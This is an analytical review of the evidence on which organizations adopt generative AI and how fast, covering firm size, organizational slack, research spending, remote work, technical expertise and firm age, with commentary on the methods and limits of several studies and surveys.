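| Overhead (SG&A) | 0.020 | 1.4 points | 0.010 | 0.7 points | No |
| Research | 0.004 | 0.3 points | 0.003 | 0.2 points | Yes |
| Software | 0.008 | 0.6 points | 0.006 | 0.4 points | No |

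Overhead has the largest coefficient, but only research remains significant in the smaller sample, so Chatterji and colleagues are right to call the association with overhead the strongest but not the most robust. The overhead result may still be real, because its estimate in the smaller sample has a standard error of 0.007 and is consistent with anything from no effect to one as large as in the full sample.

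Research also predicts adoption more strongly than its coefficient suggests. Many companies report no research, and the researchers counted these as having a stock of zero. Going from zero to $10,000 per employee raises the logarithmic measure by 9.2, which raises the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points in the full sample and 2.8 in the smaller one. A company would need more than six times as much overhead to get the same 3.7-point increase. The research result probably reflects mainly the difference between companies that do some research and companies that do none.

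Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that companies with a lot of overhead and research tend to have many desk workers, for whom a program that writes text is most useful. The industry controls remove only part of this difference, because the sectors are so broad that one includes both travel agencies and waste collectors. Companies with more buildings and machinery per employee were less likely to adopt, as we would expect if usefulness mattered more than the ability to learn.

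Together with the controls, each stock explains only 6 to 8% of the variation in which companies adopted in a given year. Low figures are normal for rare events, but they mean that many companies with large stocks did not buy ChatGPT Enterprise and some with small stocks did.

### Larger companies adopt more often but use less per employee

Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely than the other 95%. The gaps were slightly larger, at 7.2 and 11.3 points, when Chatterji and colleagues ranked companies within their own industry.

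Forecasters shouldn't apply these percentage-point gaps elsewhere, because the researchers kept only a random sample of the adopters, to protect commercially sensitive information, and did not reduce the number of non-adopters in the same way. If they kept half of the adopters, the true gaps would be about twice as large.

The ratio between groups is more reliable, because sampling shrinks both rates by the same proportion. The regression covers 9,391 company-years (one company in one year) and at most 417 adoptions, so the average chance of adoption was at most 4.4% a year. At that average, a gap of 6.9 points implies a yearly chance of about 9.6% in the top quarter and 2.7% in the rest. The largest companies were therefore at least three and a half times as likely to adopt, before accounting for other differences between companies.

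Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT, larger ones used it less per employee. A company with twice the workforce produced over a third fewer output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) per employee. But messages per active user hardly changed with company size, so the difference comes from the share of employees who use the tool at all. For example, if companies of 1,000 and 100,000 people each buy access for one department of 500, half of the first company's employees can use it, but only 0.5% of the second's.

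Depth of use also changes quickly after adoption. Among organizations that had adopted by June 2025, output roughly quadrupled by March 2026, and groups that had adopted at different times all sped up in early 2026. A company's depth of use in its first months may therefore be a poor predictor of its depth a year later.

The size result may partly reflect which product the researchers studied. OpenAI also sells a plan called ChatGPT Business, and they left its known customers out of the comparison. If these are mostly smaller companies, leaving them out makes adoption look more concentrated among large companies than it is. The sample also contains only public companies, so it can't show whether a private firm with 50 employees adopts sooner than one with ten.

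*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that companies with more employees had higher adoption scores in the technology sector, but not in other sectors. A language model read the passages on AI in these large companies' annual reports and scored each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (using AI in production and expecting financial results from it).

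The two studies may be compatible. Nearly all S&P 500 companies are large, so differences in size among them may matter less than the difference between a company of 400 people and one of 3,000. Yu and colleagues also measured something closer to depth of use. Outside the technology sector, size may help predict which companies buy a chatbot but not which ones rebuild their business around AI.

The ChatGPT Enterprise results all come from the records of one supplier, OpenAI. Three of the five researchers work there, and the other two were its paid contractors. Companies that buy AI elsewhere count as non-adopters, and if they resemble OpenAI's customers, the study understates how much adopters differ from other companies. Chatterji and colleagues also say their estimates are associations and don't show what causes adoption.

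### Remote work as an earlier investment

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, comes closer to testing cause and effect by asking whether the shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic made firms quicker to adopt generative AI when it arrived. To work remotely, many firms had to buy cloud software, organize their data and learn to manage people they rarely saw.

Using online job advertisements from 87,032 US firms, he measured adoption as the share of a firm's advertisements that mention generative AI, either as a skill the firm wants or as a tool used in the job. He compared this share in the year to September 2024 with the share of the firm's advertisements that were for remote or partly remote jobs between January 2021 and September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

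Firms that like new technology might adopt both remote work and AI, so simply comparing firms with and without remote work could mislead. Schubert therefore looked for firms that were under pressure to offer remote work because of where they hired. Suppose two insurers have similar jobs, most of which people could do from home. One hires in a city full of other office employers, and the other in a city of factories and hospitals. The first is under more pressure to offer remote work, because its staff could easily get it elsewhere. If it later adopts more AI, enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation.

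Economists call such a source of outside pressure an instrument. Schubert's instrument multiplies two figures from 2019: how many jobs people could do from home in a firm's local labor markets, and how many they could do from home at the firm itself. He also controlled for each figure separately, in case cities or firms with more office jobs adopt AI sooner for other reasons.

He estimated that a 10-point increase in the remote share of a firm's advertisements raised the share mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points, a large effect given the average share of 0.09%. The chance that a firm mentioned generative AI at all rose by 0.9 points, from a base of 3.6%. Across occupations within the same firm, a 10-point increase in remote work raised the share by 0.7 points.

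Several checks support the result. The instrument did not predict which firms were already increasing their hiring for AI skills between 2017 and 2019, as it would if it just identified technology enthusiasts. A second instrument, based on local commuting times, gave a similar estimate across firms. Leaving out technology firms halved the effect across firms but did not change it within them.

However, the estimate with the instrument is almost 12 times as large as the plain correlation between remote work and AI. Schubert explains the gap by arguing that firms that chose remote work freely were otherwise less inclined to adopt generative AI. That is possible, but a gap this large could also mean that the instrument captures some other advantage of firms with office jobs in office cities, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

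It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from know-how. Among firms that later ordered staff back to the office, the effect of remote work on AI adoption was about two and a half times as large. Schubert takes such orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to replace work that was hard to coordinate at a distance. If so, some firms adopted AI because they were disappointed with their earlier investment, rather than because they had learned from it.

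### When does usefulness turn into adoption?

Schubert also addressed the objection that firms with more investment may have more use for AI. He gave each occupation an exposure score, the share of its tasks that generative AI could make more productive. A firm's exposure is the average score of the jobs it advertises, so a firm that hires mostly technical writers would have higher exposure than one that hires mostly roofers.

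Exposed firms adopted more, but exposure led to adoption far more often at some firms than at others. The biggest difference was between firms that had hired more for data science, machine learning or deep learning and those that had hired less. Firms that had hired for more managerial roles, and for jobs involving more decisions, also adopted more at a given level of exposure. Schubert sometimes dates these hiring traits to 2022 in the text, but his equation uses data from 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT.

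He had no instrument for past hiring, so this part of the study shows only an association. But he did use an instrument for remote work, and found that remote work led firms to hire more for technical and managerial skills. Together, the two findings support his proposal that one technology changes whom a firm hires, and that those people make the next technology easier to adopt.

The main weakness is that adoption is measured by mentions of generative AI in job advertisements. A firm that recruited machine-learning engineers in 2019 will probably mention generative AI when it recruits another in 2024, because the technology is now part of the job, while a firm whose accountants all use a chatbot may never mention it in an advertisement. Some of the link between past technical hiring and AI adoption may therefore only show that firms that hired technical staff in the past are still hiring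 them.

Surveys of workers avoid this problem, and one of them had a similar result. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) covers workplaces in 35 European countries, where the share of workers using generative AI in 2024 ranged from under 3% to about a quarter. Within occupations, organizational conditions affected how far exposure to AI turned into use. Across countries and industries, the rates workers reported had a correlation of 0.86 with the rates firms reported.

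Executives give a similar account. Schubert used a language model to classify what companies told investors in earnings calls. When a call showed that a company had adopted generative AI, executives mentioned existing machine-learning or analytics capabilities that had made adoption easier 47% of the time, and existing data systems 44% of the time. These figures leave out companies that had the same capabilities but did not adopt generative AI, and executives have a reason to tell investors that past spending is paying off.

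### Why so little research compares organizations

Most research on AI at work examines why employees accept it, not why some employers adopt it first. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviews 197 articles and distinguishes acceptance (whether employees are willing to use AI), adoption (the decision to put it into use) and usage (how often and how intensively people use it). Studies identified trust in AI most often as a predictor of adoption, and Yalcinkaya and Bidwell rank fear of losing one's job as the second most important individual factor.

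The chance of using generative AI also fell with age, by 0.7 percentage points per year, in a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite. At that rate, a 50-year-old would be 14 points less likely to use it than a 30-year-old.

These findings are more useful for predicting how deeply organizations use AI than which ones adopt it. The review assumes that organizations are already willing to use AI, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how they become willing. It recommends that organizations fit AI to business goals, improve data systems, redesign work and support staff, especially through training. These recommendations cover what helps an AI project succeed, but they can't show how much sooner an organization with good data adopts than one without. That requires comparing adopters with non-adopters, as the studies of ChatGPT accounts and job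 advertisements do.

### AI specialists, technical staff and people who know the work

"In-house expertise" can refer to at least three groups. AI specialists build, train or adapt models. General technical staff run software, networks and databases. Workers such as an insurer's claims handlers know the business process that AI would change. The evidence that expertise speeds up adoption is strongest for general technical staff, though the effect appears small.

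Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues (2025), in *Human after all*, studied about 9,000 French firms with at least ten employees. They asked whether the mix of occupations in a firm predicted its use of AI in 2018, when business AI mostly made predictions from data. Engineers in information and communication technology (ICT) were the only occupational group with a robust effect. The shares of managers and of other technical staff showed no clear pattern.

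Some firms may have hired engineers because they had already decided to use AI. To rule this out, Fontanelli and colleagues predicted each firm's staffing in 2018 from its staffing in 2011, when few French firms could have been planning for AI. This doesn't rule out lasting differences between firms, since a business that relied on data in 2011 probably needed more engineers and had more use for AI later. They reduced this problem by comparing firms in the same industry and region and controlling for their age, sales and existing digital systems.

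Engineers made a difference both in firms that developed their own AI and in firms that bought it from a supplier. So they seem to do more than build models, perhaps also choosing products and connecting them to the firm's data. The effect appeared only in services, including ICT services, and not in manufacturing, utilities or construction.

The effect is also small. *The role of human capital for AI adoption*, an earlier version of the study by Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, estimates that if firms without AI raised their share of ICT engineers from 1.66% to the 6.7% found in firms with AI, their chance of adopting it would rise by 0.81 percentage points. A firm with 200 employees would need to go from about three engineers to about 13 for that gain. Closing the gap for all French firms would take about 215,000 more engineers, over half of the country's current number.

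The theory of absorptive capacity predicts that engineers matter less for starting to use a chatbot than for redesigning work around AI. The French data can't test this prediction because they come from before ChatGPT.

The evidence on AI specialists is less reliable. Schubert's study found the largest differences for data science, machine learning and deep learning, the skills closest to this group, but his measure of adoption is itself based on hiring. AI specialists are also too rare to help much with a forecast for the whole economy. At least nine in ten firms in his sample did not mention machine learning in any job advertisement in 2019. Knowing which firms did might help identify a few early adopters, but it can't help rank the rest.

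There is no comparable test for workers who know the business process. Almost every organization has some, so counting them would show little. Organizations differ more in whether these workers can also use AI. Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, found that investors in large US public companies put a higher value on a company's investment in AI and data science when the relevant skills were spread among its experts in fields such as marketing or finance, rather than confined to technical specialists. By 2016, only a third of US job listings that asked for such skills were for information technology jobs.

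Tambe's result measures how much investors think AI is worth to a company, not how soon the company adopts it. Spreading skills among other staff may make AI more valuable once a company has it. It could also speed up adoption, since a claims handler who understands AI can spot uses that a programmer would miss. Stock market data can't show whether it does.

Evidence from ChatGPT use is mixed on whether process knowledge matters. Chatterji and colleagues looked at users' job titles in 1,764 organizations six months after each adopted ChatGPT. In the average organization, engineers and other technical practitioners made up only about 11% of weekly users, although many users had no usable job title. Analysts and marketing staff sent more messages than their average colleague. So most everyday use does not seem to depend on being an engineer.

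But the heaviest users were trainees and people early in their careers, who sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organization. They usually know the business process least, so they may use ChatGPT to fill gaps in their knowledge, or they may do more of the writing and searching it is good at. The number of messages doesn't measure how valuable each one is. A manager who uses AI once to redesign how a department handles claims may change more than a trainee who asks it 50 questions a week.

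## Are larger organizations faster, and is slack the reason?

Larger organizations tend to have more technical staff, research and overhead, and size is much easier to look up than any of these. Headcount helps forecasters because large organizations use AI more often than small ones wherever statisticians publish rates for both. The reason is less clear. One common suggestion is organizational slack, or spare resources, but large organizations differ from small ones in many other ways, one of which is simple arithmetic.

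### Adoption rates by size

In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in spring 2026, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% of those with four or fewer.

British businesses report more AI use, and use again rises with business size. In *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees reported using AI in June 2026, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. The ONS counted a business as a user if it reported using at least one AI technology from a list.

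The gap is widest in figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 52.0% of large firms used AI, compared with 17.4% of small firms and 20.2% of firms overall (OECD, 2026). Small firms here have 10 to 49 employees, so the comparison leaves out the smallest businesses.

The British government has also run a telephone survey on AI use twice. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 16% of businesses with at least five employees used AI in early 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the second survey in October 2026. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the rate had risen to 32% overall and was 52% among larger firms.

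| Source | Period | Smaller group | Larger group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Spring 2026 | 4 or fewer employees: under 20% | 250 or more: 37% | Over 17 | Over 1.8 |
| ONS | June 2026 | 0 to 9 employees: 28% | 250 or more: 49% | 21 | 1.8 |
| OECD | 2025 | Small firms: 17.4% | Large firms: 52.0% | 35 | 3.0 |
| DSIT | Feb to May 2025 | Micro businesses: 14% | Large businesses: 36% | 22 | 2.6 |
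| Ingham | Jan to April 2026 | All businesses: 32% | Larger firms: 52% | 20 | 1.6 |

All these rates are firm-weighted shares of current AI users. The questions differ, so the safe comparisons are within a row.

Large firms may look like fast adopters partly because many of them are in industries such as telecommunications, where AI is useful to firms of any size. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Average firm size had no significant link with adoption once they adjusted for differences between countries and between industries. The link appeared only when they dropped one of those adjustments.

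Size may still matter within an industry despite that result, because very different mixes of firm sizes can have the same average. Ten firms with 60 workers each have the same average size as nine firms with 10 workers and one with 510. If only firms with at least 50 workers adopted AI, the adoption rate would be 100% in the first group and 10% in the second. Chatterji and colleagues still found the size gap among US public companies when they ranked companies within their own industry.

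### Is the gap widening or closing?

The answer depends on how one measures the gap between large and small firms. Suppose large firms' adoption rate goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years, and small firms start at 4% and follow exactly one year behind. The gap in percentage points grows from 6 to 25, then shrinks to 15, and the ratio of the two rates falls from 2.5 to 1.2, even though the lag stays at one year.

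ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the International Council for Small Business, has figures for OECD economies that fit the early part of this pattern:

| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 | Share of 2023 non-adopters that had adopted by 2025 (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% | 11% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% | 18% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% | 31% |

The gap between large and small firms' adoption rates widened by 11 percentage points, although the ratio of the two rates fell from 4.3 to 3.0. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the net hazard rate over two years. It was almost three times as high for large firms as for small ones.

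The delay is more useful for forecasting adoption speed than the gap or the ratio. By 2025 small firms had not reached the rate that large firms had in 2023. If their odds of adoption keep growing as they did over those two years, they will reach it about 17 months after the 2025 survey, nearly three and a half years after the large firms. The delay seems to be shrinking only slowly, since large firms' odds of using AI were 5.8 times those of small firms in 2023 and 5.1 times in 2025.

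In Britain the gap is closing a little faster. Large businesses were 20 points ahead of the average business in both government surveys, but their odds of adopting AI fell from about 2.9 times the average to 2.3 times. This assumes that "large" in the first survey and "larger" in the second refer to roughly the same firms.

In the United States, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau. It has probably started rising again among smaller firms since then, because the national rate went from 19.8% in early May to 24.6% in early October. Nine in ten responses to the bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, so firms with 50 or more could have caused the whole increase only if their adoption rate had risen by nearly 50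 percentage points in five months.

### What size may stand for

Headcount doesn't make anyone use AI. It goes along with several things that might, and slack is only one of them.

Larger firms can spread fixed costs over more work. A firm may have to check an AI tool's security, write rules for staff and connect the tool to its records, which together cost about the same for 2,000 workers as for 20. Suppose this set-up costs $10,000 and AI saves $200 per worker in the first year. AI then pays for itself within a year at firms with at least 50 workers. If ready-made tools cut the set-up cost to $1,000, it does so at firms with as few as five workers. If fixed costs are why larger firms adopt AI faster, small firms should catch up as it gets easier to set up.

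Larger firms are also more likely to employ specialists. The ONS found that about 2% of the smallest British businesses had recruited staff with AI skills, compared with 10% of those with 250 or more employees. But specialists probably explain only a small part of the adoption gap. In the French data from 2018, giving firms without AI as many ICT engineers as those with it would have raised their chance of adoption by less than one percentage point. Few firms used AI then, so the effect may be bigger now, but it would have to be many times bigger to explain a 35-point gap.

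A third possibility is that larger firms have more tasks on which someone could try AI. A roofing company with six workers may have one person who writes letters and sends invoices. A construction group has lawyers, recruiters, accountants and a marketing team, and it becomes an adopter if just one of them finds AI useful.

Payment records give some support to this explanation. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks 4.6 million small US businesses with accounts at the bank from 2019 to 2025. It counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, which is a looser test than regular use and leaves out free tools. Businesses with employees adopted more than those without, whatever their revenue. If money were the main obstacle, a solo consultant with $500,000 in annual revenue should be at least as likely to adopt as a café with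 four staff and the same revenue.

The result suggests that having more people matters separately from having more money, although the comparison isn't perfect. People who work alone may use free versions or pay with a personal card, and the bank would miss both. High revenue also doesn't always leave spare cash.

### How counting alone favors large firms

More people would raise the adoption rate even if none of them were any quicker to try AI. Suppose every department of 20 people has a 5% chance of starting to use AI in a given year, regardless of which firm it belongs to. If a firm has *n* such departments and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them starts is

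1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Firm | Departments | Chance that the firm reports some AI use after a year | Expected share of departments using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 workers | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 200 workers | 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 workers | 50 | 92% | 5% |

Workers at the big firms here are no more likely to use AI than workers at the small ones, but a survey of these firms would still show a huge gap in adoption by size. An analyst might mistakenly credit that gap to the big firms' budgets or managers.

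This effect is large enough to produce the whole gap in the OECD figures. A large firm can be treated as a group of small firms, each with a 17.4% chance of using AI. A group of four has a 53% chance that at least one member uses it, which is almost exactly the rate for large firms. But a firm with 250 workers is as big as ten firms with 25, and a group of ten would have an 85% chance. So large firms report using AI less often than groups of independent small firms with the same total number of workers would.

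The shortfall has at least two likely causes. Departments of the same firm don't decide independently, because one security team can approve or block a tool for everybody. And whoever answers the survey may not know what other departments are doing. If a firm's departments all move together, the counting effect disappears and the gap needs another explanation.

Depth of use helps to distinguish these explanations. If big firms have higher adoption rates mainly because they have more departments, their AI use should be less extensive. The ONS found that 9% of AI users with 250 or more employees described their use as extensive, compared with 17% of users with fewer than ten. Multiplying by the adoption rates shows that about 4% of all large businesses and about 5% of the smallest use AI extensively, so the size gap disappears on this measure. Consistent with this, Chatterji and colleagues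 found that larger companies use ChatGPT less per employee.

The ONS had only just introduced the question, and large businesses were much more likely to say they were unsure. Small firms are also more likely to reach extensive use by chance. If every worker has a 30% chance of using AI, more than half the staff will be users in 22% of three-person firms, where two users are enough, but in practically no firm with 300 people.

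The wording of a survey question can therefore matter more than any trait of the organization. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports on a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries, in which around 70% used AI to some degree in 2025, while 7% described their use as significant. Size should be a good predictor of whether a firm uses AI at all, but there is much less reason to expect it to predict significant use.

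### What slack is

The idea of slack comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March. They saw a firm as a coalition of workers, managers, owners, suppliers and customers, each of whom stays only if the firm gives them enough. Slack is the difference between the resources the firm has and those it needs to keep the coalition together. It is often part of ordinary spending, such as the salaries of two more people than a department's work requires.

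The slack a firm builds up in good years cushions it in bad ones. Cyert and March argued that slack also funds innovations that a department wants to try but managers would reject if money were tight. A marketing team with a quiet month can try an AI image tool without first having to prove that it will increase sales.

But they also described how organizations can innovate without slack. When results fall below target, managers search for a fix, and they may find a new technology. Many British adopters told DSIT's interviewers that they had taken up AI mainly to stay competitive, and one large firm called it "imperative to survival". So a struggling company might adopt as early as a comfortable one, and across a large sample the effects of slack and poor results could cancel out.

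L. J. Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh later separated resources that a firm can use at once, resources tied up in its running costs, and resources it could raise from outside. For AI, the important examples are spare cash, staff time and borrowing capacity:

- Spare cash pays for subscriptions, outside consultants and computing. A charity may have money in the bank and still lack this kind of slack if its funders have earmarked every grant for the year.
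- Borrowing capacity matters for big projects, such as replacing the software that holds a company's records. It helps less with training staff or cleaning up data. As Cette and colleagues note, firms often find it hard to pledge such investments as collateral, partly because the returns are uncertain.
- Staff time is what people need to find a use for AI, test it and correct its mistakes. A firm can have plenty of cash and no free hours, like an accounting practice in the last week before a tax deadline.

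Size and slack are different things. A hospital with 5,000 staff and a full emergency department may have no slack, while a three-person design studio between contracts has a lot. But size makes slack easier to use. If 1% of working time is free, a firm with ten people has four spare hours a week, probably in scattered minutes. A firm with 1,000 people has 400 hours, the equivalent of ten full-time workers, so it could assign one person to AI full time and gets its AI project sooner, even with no more slack per person.

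### Can there be too much slack?

Economists have often seen slack as waste, while many organization theorists have seen it as the source of new ideas. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tried to reconcile these views in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They surveyed managers of more than 250 departments in subsidiaries of two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked how badly the department's output would suffer if it lost 10% of its staff time to unrelated work, or 10% of its budget. The less damage a manager expected, the more slack the department had. The managers also reported their department's recent innovations.

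Innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell, an inverted U. Nohria and Gulati argued that departments with too little slack can't experiment because every failure hurts this year's results, while those with too much lose discipline, so they start weak projects and keep them going too long.

The number of useful innovations peaks at a moderate level of slack because it depends on both how many trials a department runs and what share of them succeed. Suppose a department with little slack runs two trials a year and half succeed, so it gets one useful innovation. With more slack, it runs five trials a little less carefully and 40% succeed, so it gets two. With a great deal of slack, it runs ten and hardly checks them, so only 15% succeed and it gets one or two.

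Comparing departments of the same two companies was a good design for its purpose because it removed many differences in ownership and strategy. But the same managers judged both their slack and their innovations, and a survey at one moment can't show which came first. A department whose new methods have saved time will also report that it could spare 10% of its staff.

The inverted U also applies less well to AI adoption than to innovation in general, because an organization counts as an adopter whether or not its use of AI is worth the money. Past the curve's peak, the department in the example is still running ten trials, and careless managers will let more of them become part of regular work. As slack increases, I expect the rate of adoption to keep rising or level off, while the value organizations get from AI peaks and then falls.

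### Does slack speed up AI adoption?

Slack was positively linked to innovation in Damanpour's meta-analysis, but that covered innovations of every kind. None of the comparisons by size directly tests whether slack speeds up AI adoption. A direct test would take organizations of the same size in the same industry, measure their spare cash, credit and staff time before AI tools came out, and record when each one adopted them.

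Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Enterprise comes fairly close to testing the role of slack, although that wasn't its aim. Companies that already had more overhead per employee were more likely to adopt, and management researchers often use overhead as a sign of slack tied up in a firm's costs. But the link was not statistically significant outside technology and research-heavy industries. Overhead also includes spending on training, procedures and office staff, so the link may have little to do with spare resources.

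Evidence on cash is just as hard to interpret. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran et al., 2024) found that young US firms with venture capital were more likely to use early forms of AI. Venture capital gives a firm money to experiment with, but investors also pick firms that already plan to build something with new technology.

If slack were essential for adopting AI, new businesses should adopt late, because most are short of both money and time. In the JPMorganChase data, 6.5% of businesses that started in 2025 paid for an AI service in their first month, up from 1.2% of those that started in 2019. The 2025 group took six months to reach 10% adoption, compared with 77 months for the 2019 group.

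New firms look about 13 times faster in that comparison mostly because they were founded later. Time is counted from January of each group's first year, but every group from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% between December 2024 and July 2025, when the tools had become good and cheap enough. New firms got there at about the same time as older ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a firm must build up slack before it can start.

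The evidence that slack speeds up the first use of AI is weak. Slack may matter more for redesigning work, where a firm has to pay for months of effort before it sees a return.

### Is staff time now scarcer than money?

Starting to use AI costs very little cash. According to JPMorganChase, small businesses that first paid for AI in 2019 or 2021 began at a median of about $50 a month, while those that began in 2024 paid about $20. Two years later, the 2024 group was paying about $28. If an employee costs $30 an hour, ten hours spent testing a tool would cost $300, more than a year's subscription at $20 a month.

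European surveys also suggest that price has become less important. In a survey used by Cette and colleagues, only about 4% of firms cited cost as a reason for not using AI, while close to a fifth cited "mismatch", which covers a lack of expertise or suitable data, incompatible equipment, or no use for AI in the business. The share citing a lack of expertise rose the most between 2021 and 2025.

They then tested which complaints were associated with low adoption, measured as the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. On average over 2021 to 2024, this share was significantly lower where more firms complained about cost, but was unrelated to complaints about mismatch. In 2025, adoption was no longer linked to complaints about cost, but a one-standard-deviation increase in complaints about mismatch was associated with adoption 0.27 standard deviations lower.

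Cette and colleagues give two reasons for caution about cost. AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers, so prices could rise again. And some firms that cite a lack of expertise may mean they can't afford to hire or train anyone.

British surveys rank the obstacles similarly. Ingham reports that 78% of firms planning to adopt AI cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of its uses, as did 67% of firms already using it. Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. In the ONS survey, 7% to 14% of businesses in each size band said cost had prevented or delayed adoption. Businesses with 100 to 249 employees cited lack of expertise most often, at about 18%. They may be too large to rely on what individual staff pick up but too small to have a specialist team.

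Cost still stops some firms. DSIT reports that in the 2025 survey, 76% of businesses that named high costs as a barrier rated it as significant. Money also becomes important again once firms use AI heavily. Ramp's heaviest users spend thousands of dollars per employee each month.

None of this measures staff time directly. The European survey offered eight reasons for not using AI, and being too busy wasn't one of them, but several of the popular answers probably include it. For example, businesses that lacked expertise mostly responded by training their existing staff, which takes people away from their work even when the course is free. The ONS found that 62% of these businesses were training or retraining staff, compared with 26% of businesses that reported no barriers.

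Finding a business case takes time too. According to Ingham, the share of British businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. Few businesses can have changed what they do that quickly, so some probably saw better tools, and others probably finally had someone look into what AI could do for them.

For a first use of AI, staff time is probably scarcer than money in most firms, though the surveys can't separate a lack of time from a lack of know-how. A firm with free hours but nobody able to judge the results may be no faster than a busy one. Seasonal businesses offer a way to test whether time is the obstacle. If it is, tax accountants should start using AI in the months after their filing deadlines, and hotels in the low season, even though their cash is often lowest then.

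## Does permanence speed adoption or slow it?

Permanence, meaning how long an organization has existed and expects to go on existing, should make investing in a new technology easier, because a lasting organization can put off trying it until a better time. An accounting firm that is too busy to try AI in April can try it in June, while a political campaign that waits until after the election will have closed. But long-lived organizations have built procedures, computer systems and careers around older ways of working, which should make them slower. The evidence so far suggests that a firm's age is a poor guide to whether it uses AI at all, but that older firms have more trouble building AI into their main work.

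### Time to recover the cost

Suppose an AI system costs $60,000 to set up and saves $10,000 a month, so that it pays for itself in six months. An organization that will close in four months would save $40,000 and end up $20,000 worse off. It should decline, however skilled its staff are. If setup costs only $5,000, the system pays for itself in two weeks, and the same organization should accept. In general, adopting is worthwhile if

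remaining months > setup cost ÷ monthly saving.

An organization's expected lifetime therefore matters a lot for expensive projects but very little for cheap ones. Almost every organization will last long enough to get its money back on a $20 chatbot subscription.

The relevant lifetime is that of the organization that pays for the system and keeps it. A building company that runs one four-month project after another would recover the $60,000 halfway through its second project, if it can move the system from site to site. The company also keeps what its staff learn about where the system makes mistakes, which makes its next use of AI cheaper.

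But an organization with a long future also has time to wait. Suppose the setup cost will fall from $60,000 to $5,000 in three months. A permanent company that waits gives up $30,000 in savings over those months but spends $55,000 less on setup, so it comes out $25,000 ahead. The organization with four months left should wait too, because in its last month it can pay $5,000 to save $10,000. Both adopt on the same day, even though one may last for decades afterward and the other for only a month. A long expected lifetime gives an organization more time to recover the cost of adopting early, but when prices are falling quickly, it may still do better to wait.

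### Why old organizations change slowly

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained why the organizations that survive tend to be hard to change. Customers, lenders and regulators prefer organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. Doing both requires fixed routines and clear lines of authority, and organizations without them are more likely to fail. Most survivors therefore have strong routines, which make change difficult. Hannan and Freeman called this structural inertia and expected it to increase with age.

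An insurer founded in 1950 might process claims with 1990s software that only a few employees fully understand. It has promoted people for knowing that software, and they would lose status if AI took over the work. Its auditors know the current procedure and would have to learn to check a new one. These obstacles exist because the insurer has handled claims reliably for a long time, so slow adoption isn't necessarily a sign of bad management.

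Hannan and Freeman separated an organization's core (its mission, lines of authority, main technology and the market it serves) from its more peripheral features. They argued that changing the core raises the risk of failure, even though old organizations can change, because for a while the organization has to operate without tested routines, as a new one does. Letting AI decide claims would change the insurer's core, but giving its staff a chatbot would not. If the theory is right, age should slow the redesign of work much more than it slows the first use of AI.

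### Do older firms use AI less?

In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, older firms were less likely to use AI, but this was no longer true once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The comparison by firm age covers only the survey's British firms, about 2,800 firms that answered a Bank of England panel either in early 2025 or between November 2025 and January 2026. A firm counted as a user if it currently used at least one AI technology from a list.

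Before any adjustment, the rate of AI use was 0.11 percentage points lower for each additional year of a firm's age, or 5.5 points lower for a firm 50 years older than another. Among firms in the same industry, after adjustment for size, productivity, wages, growth and the age of the firm's directors, the older firm was about 7.5 points more likely to use AI. Neither estimate is precise, and the unadjusted one is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

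Directors' age was a more reliable predictor. After the same adjustments, a firm whose directors were ten years older on average was about six percentage points less likely to use AI. Old firms probably look slow to adopt AI in the raw figures partly because they tend to have older directors.

Whether to adjust for directors' ages depends on what a forecaster knows. If an old firm is slow because the same people have run it for 30 years, their age is one of the ways permanence slows adoption, and adjusting for it understates that effect. A forecaster who knows only when a firm was founded should use the unadjusted figure. One who also knows the directors' ages has little reason to predict slower adoption because the firm is old.

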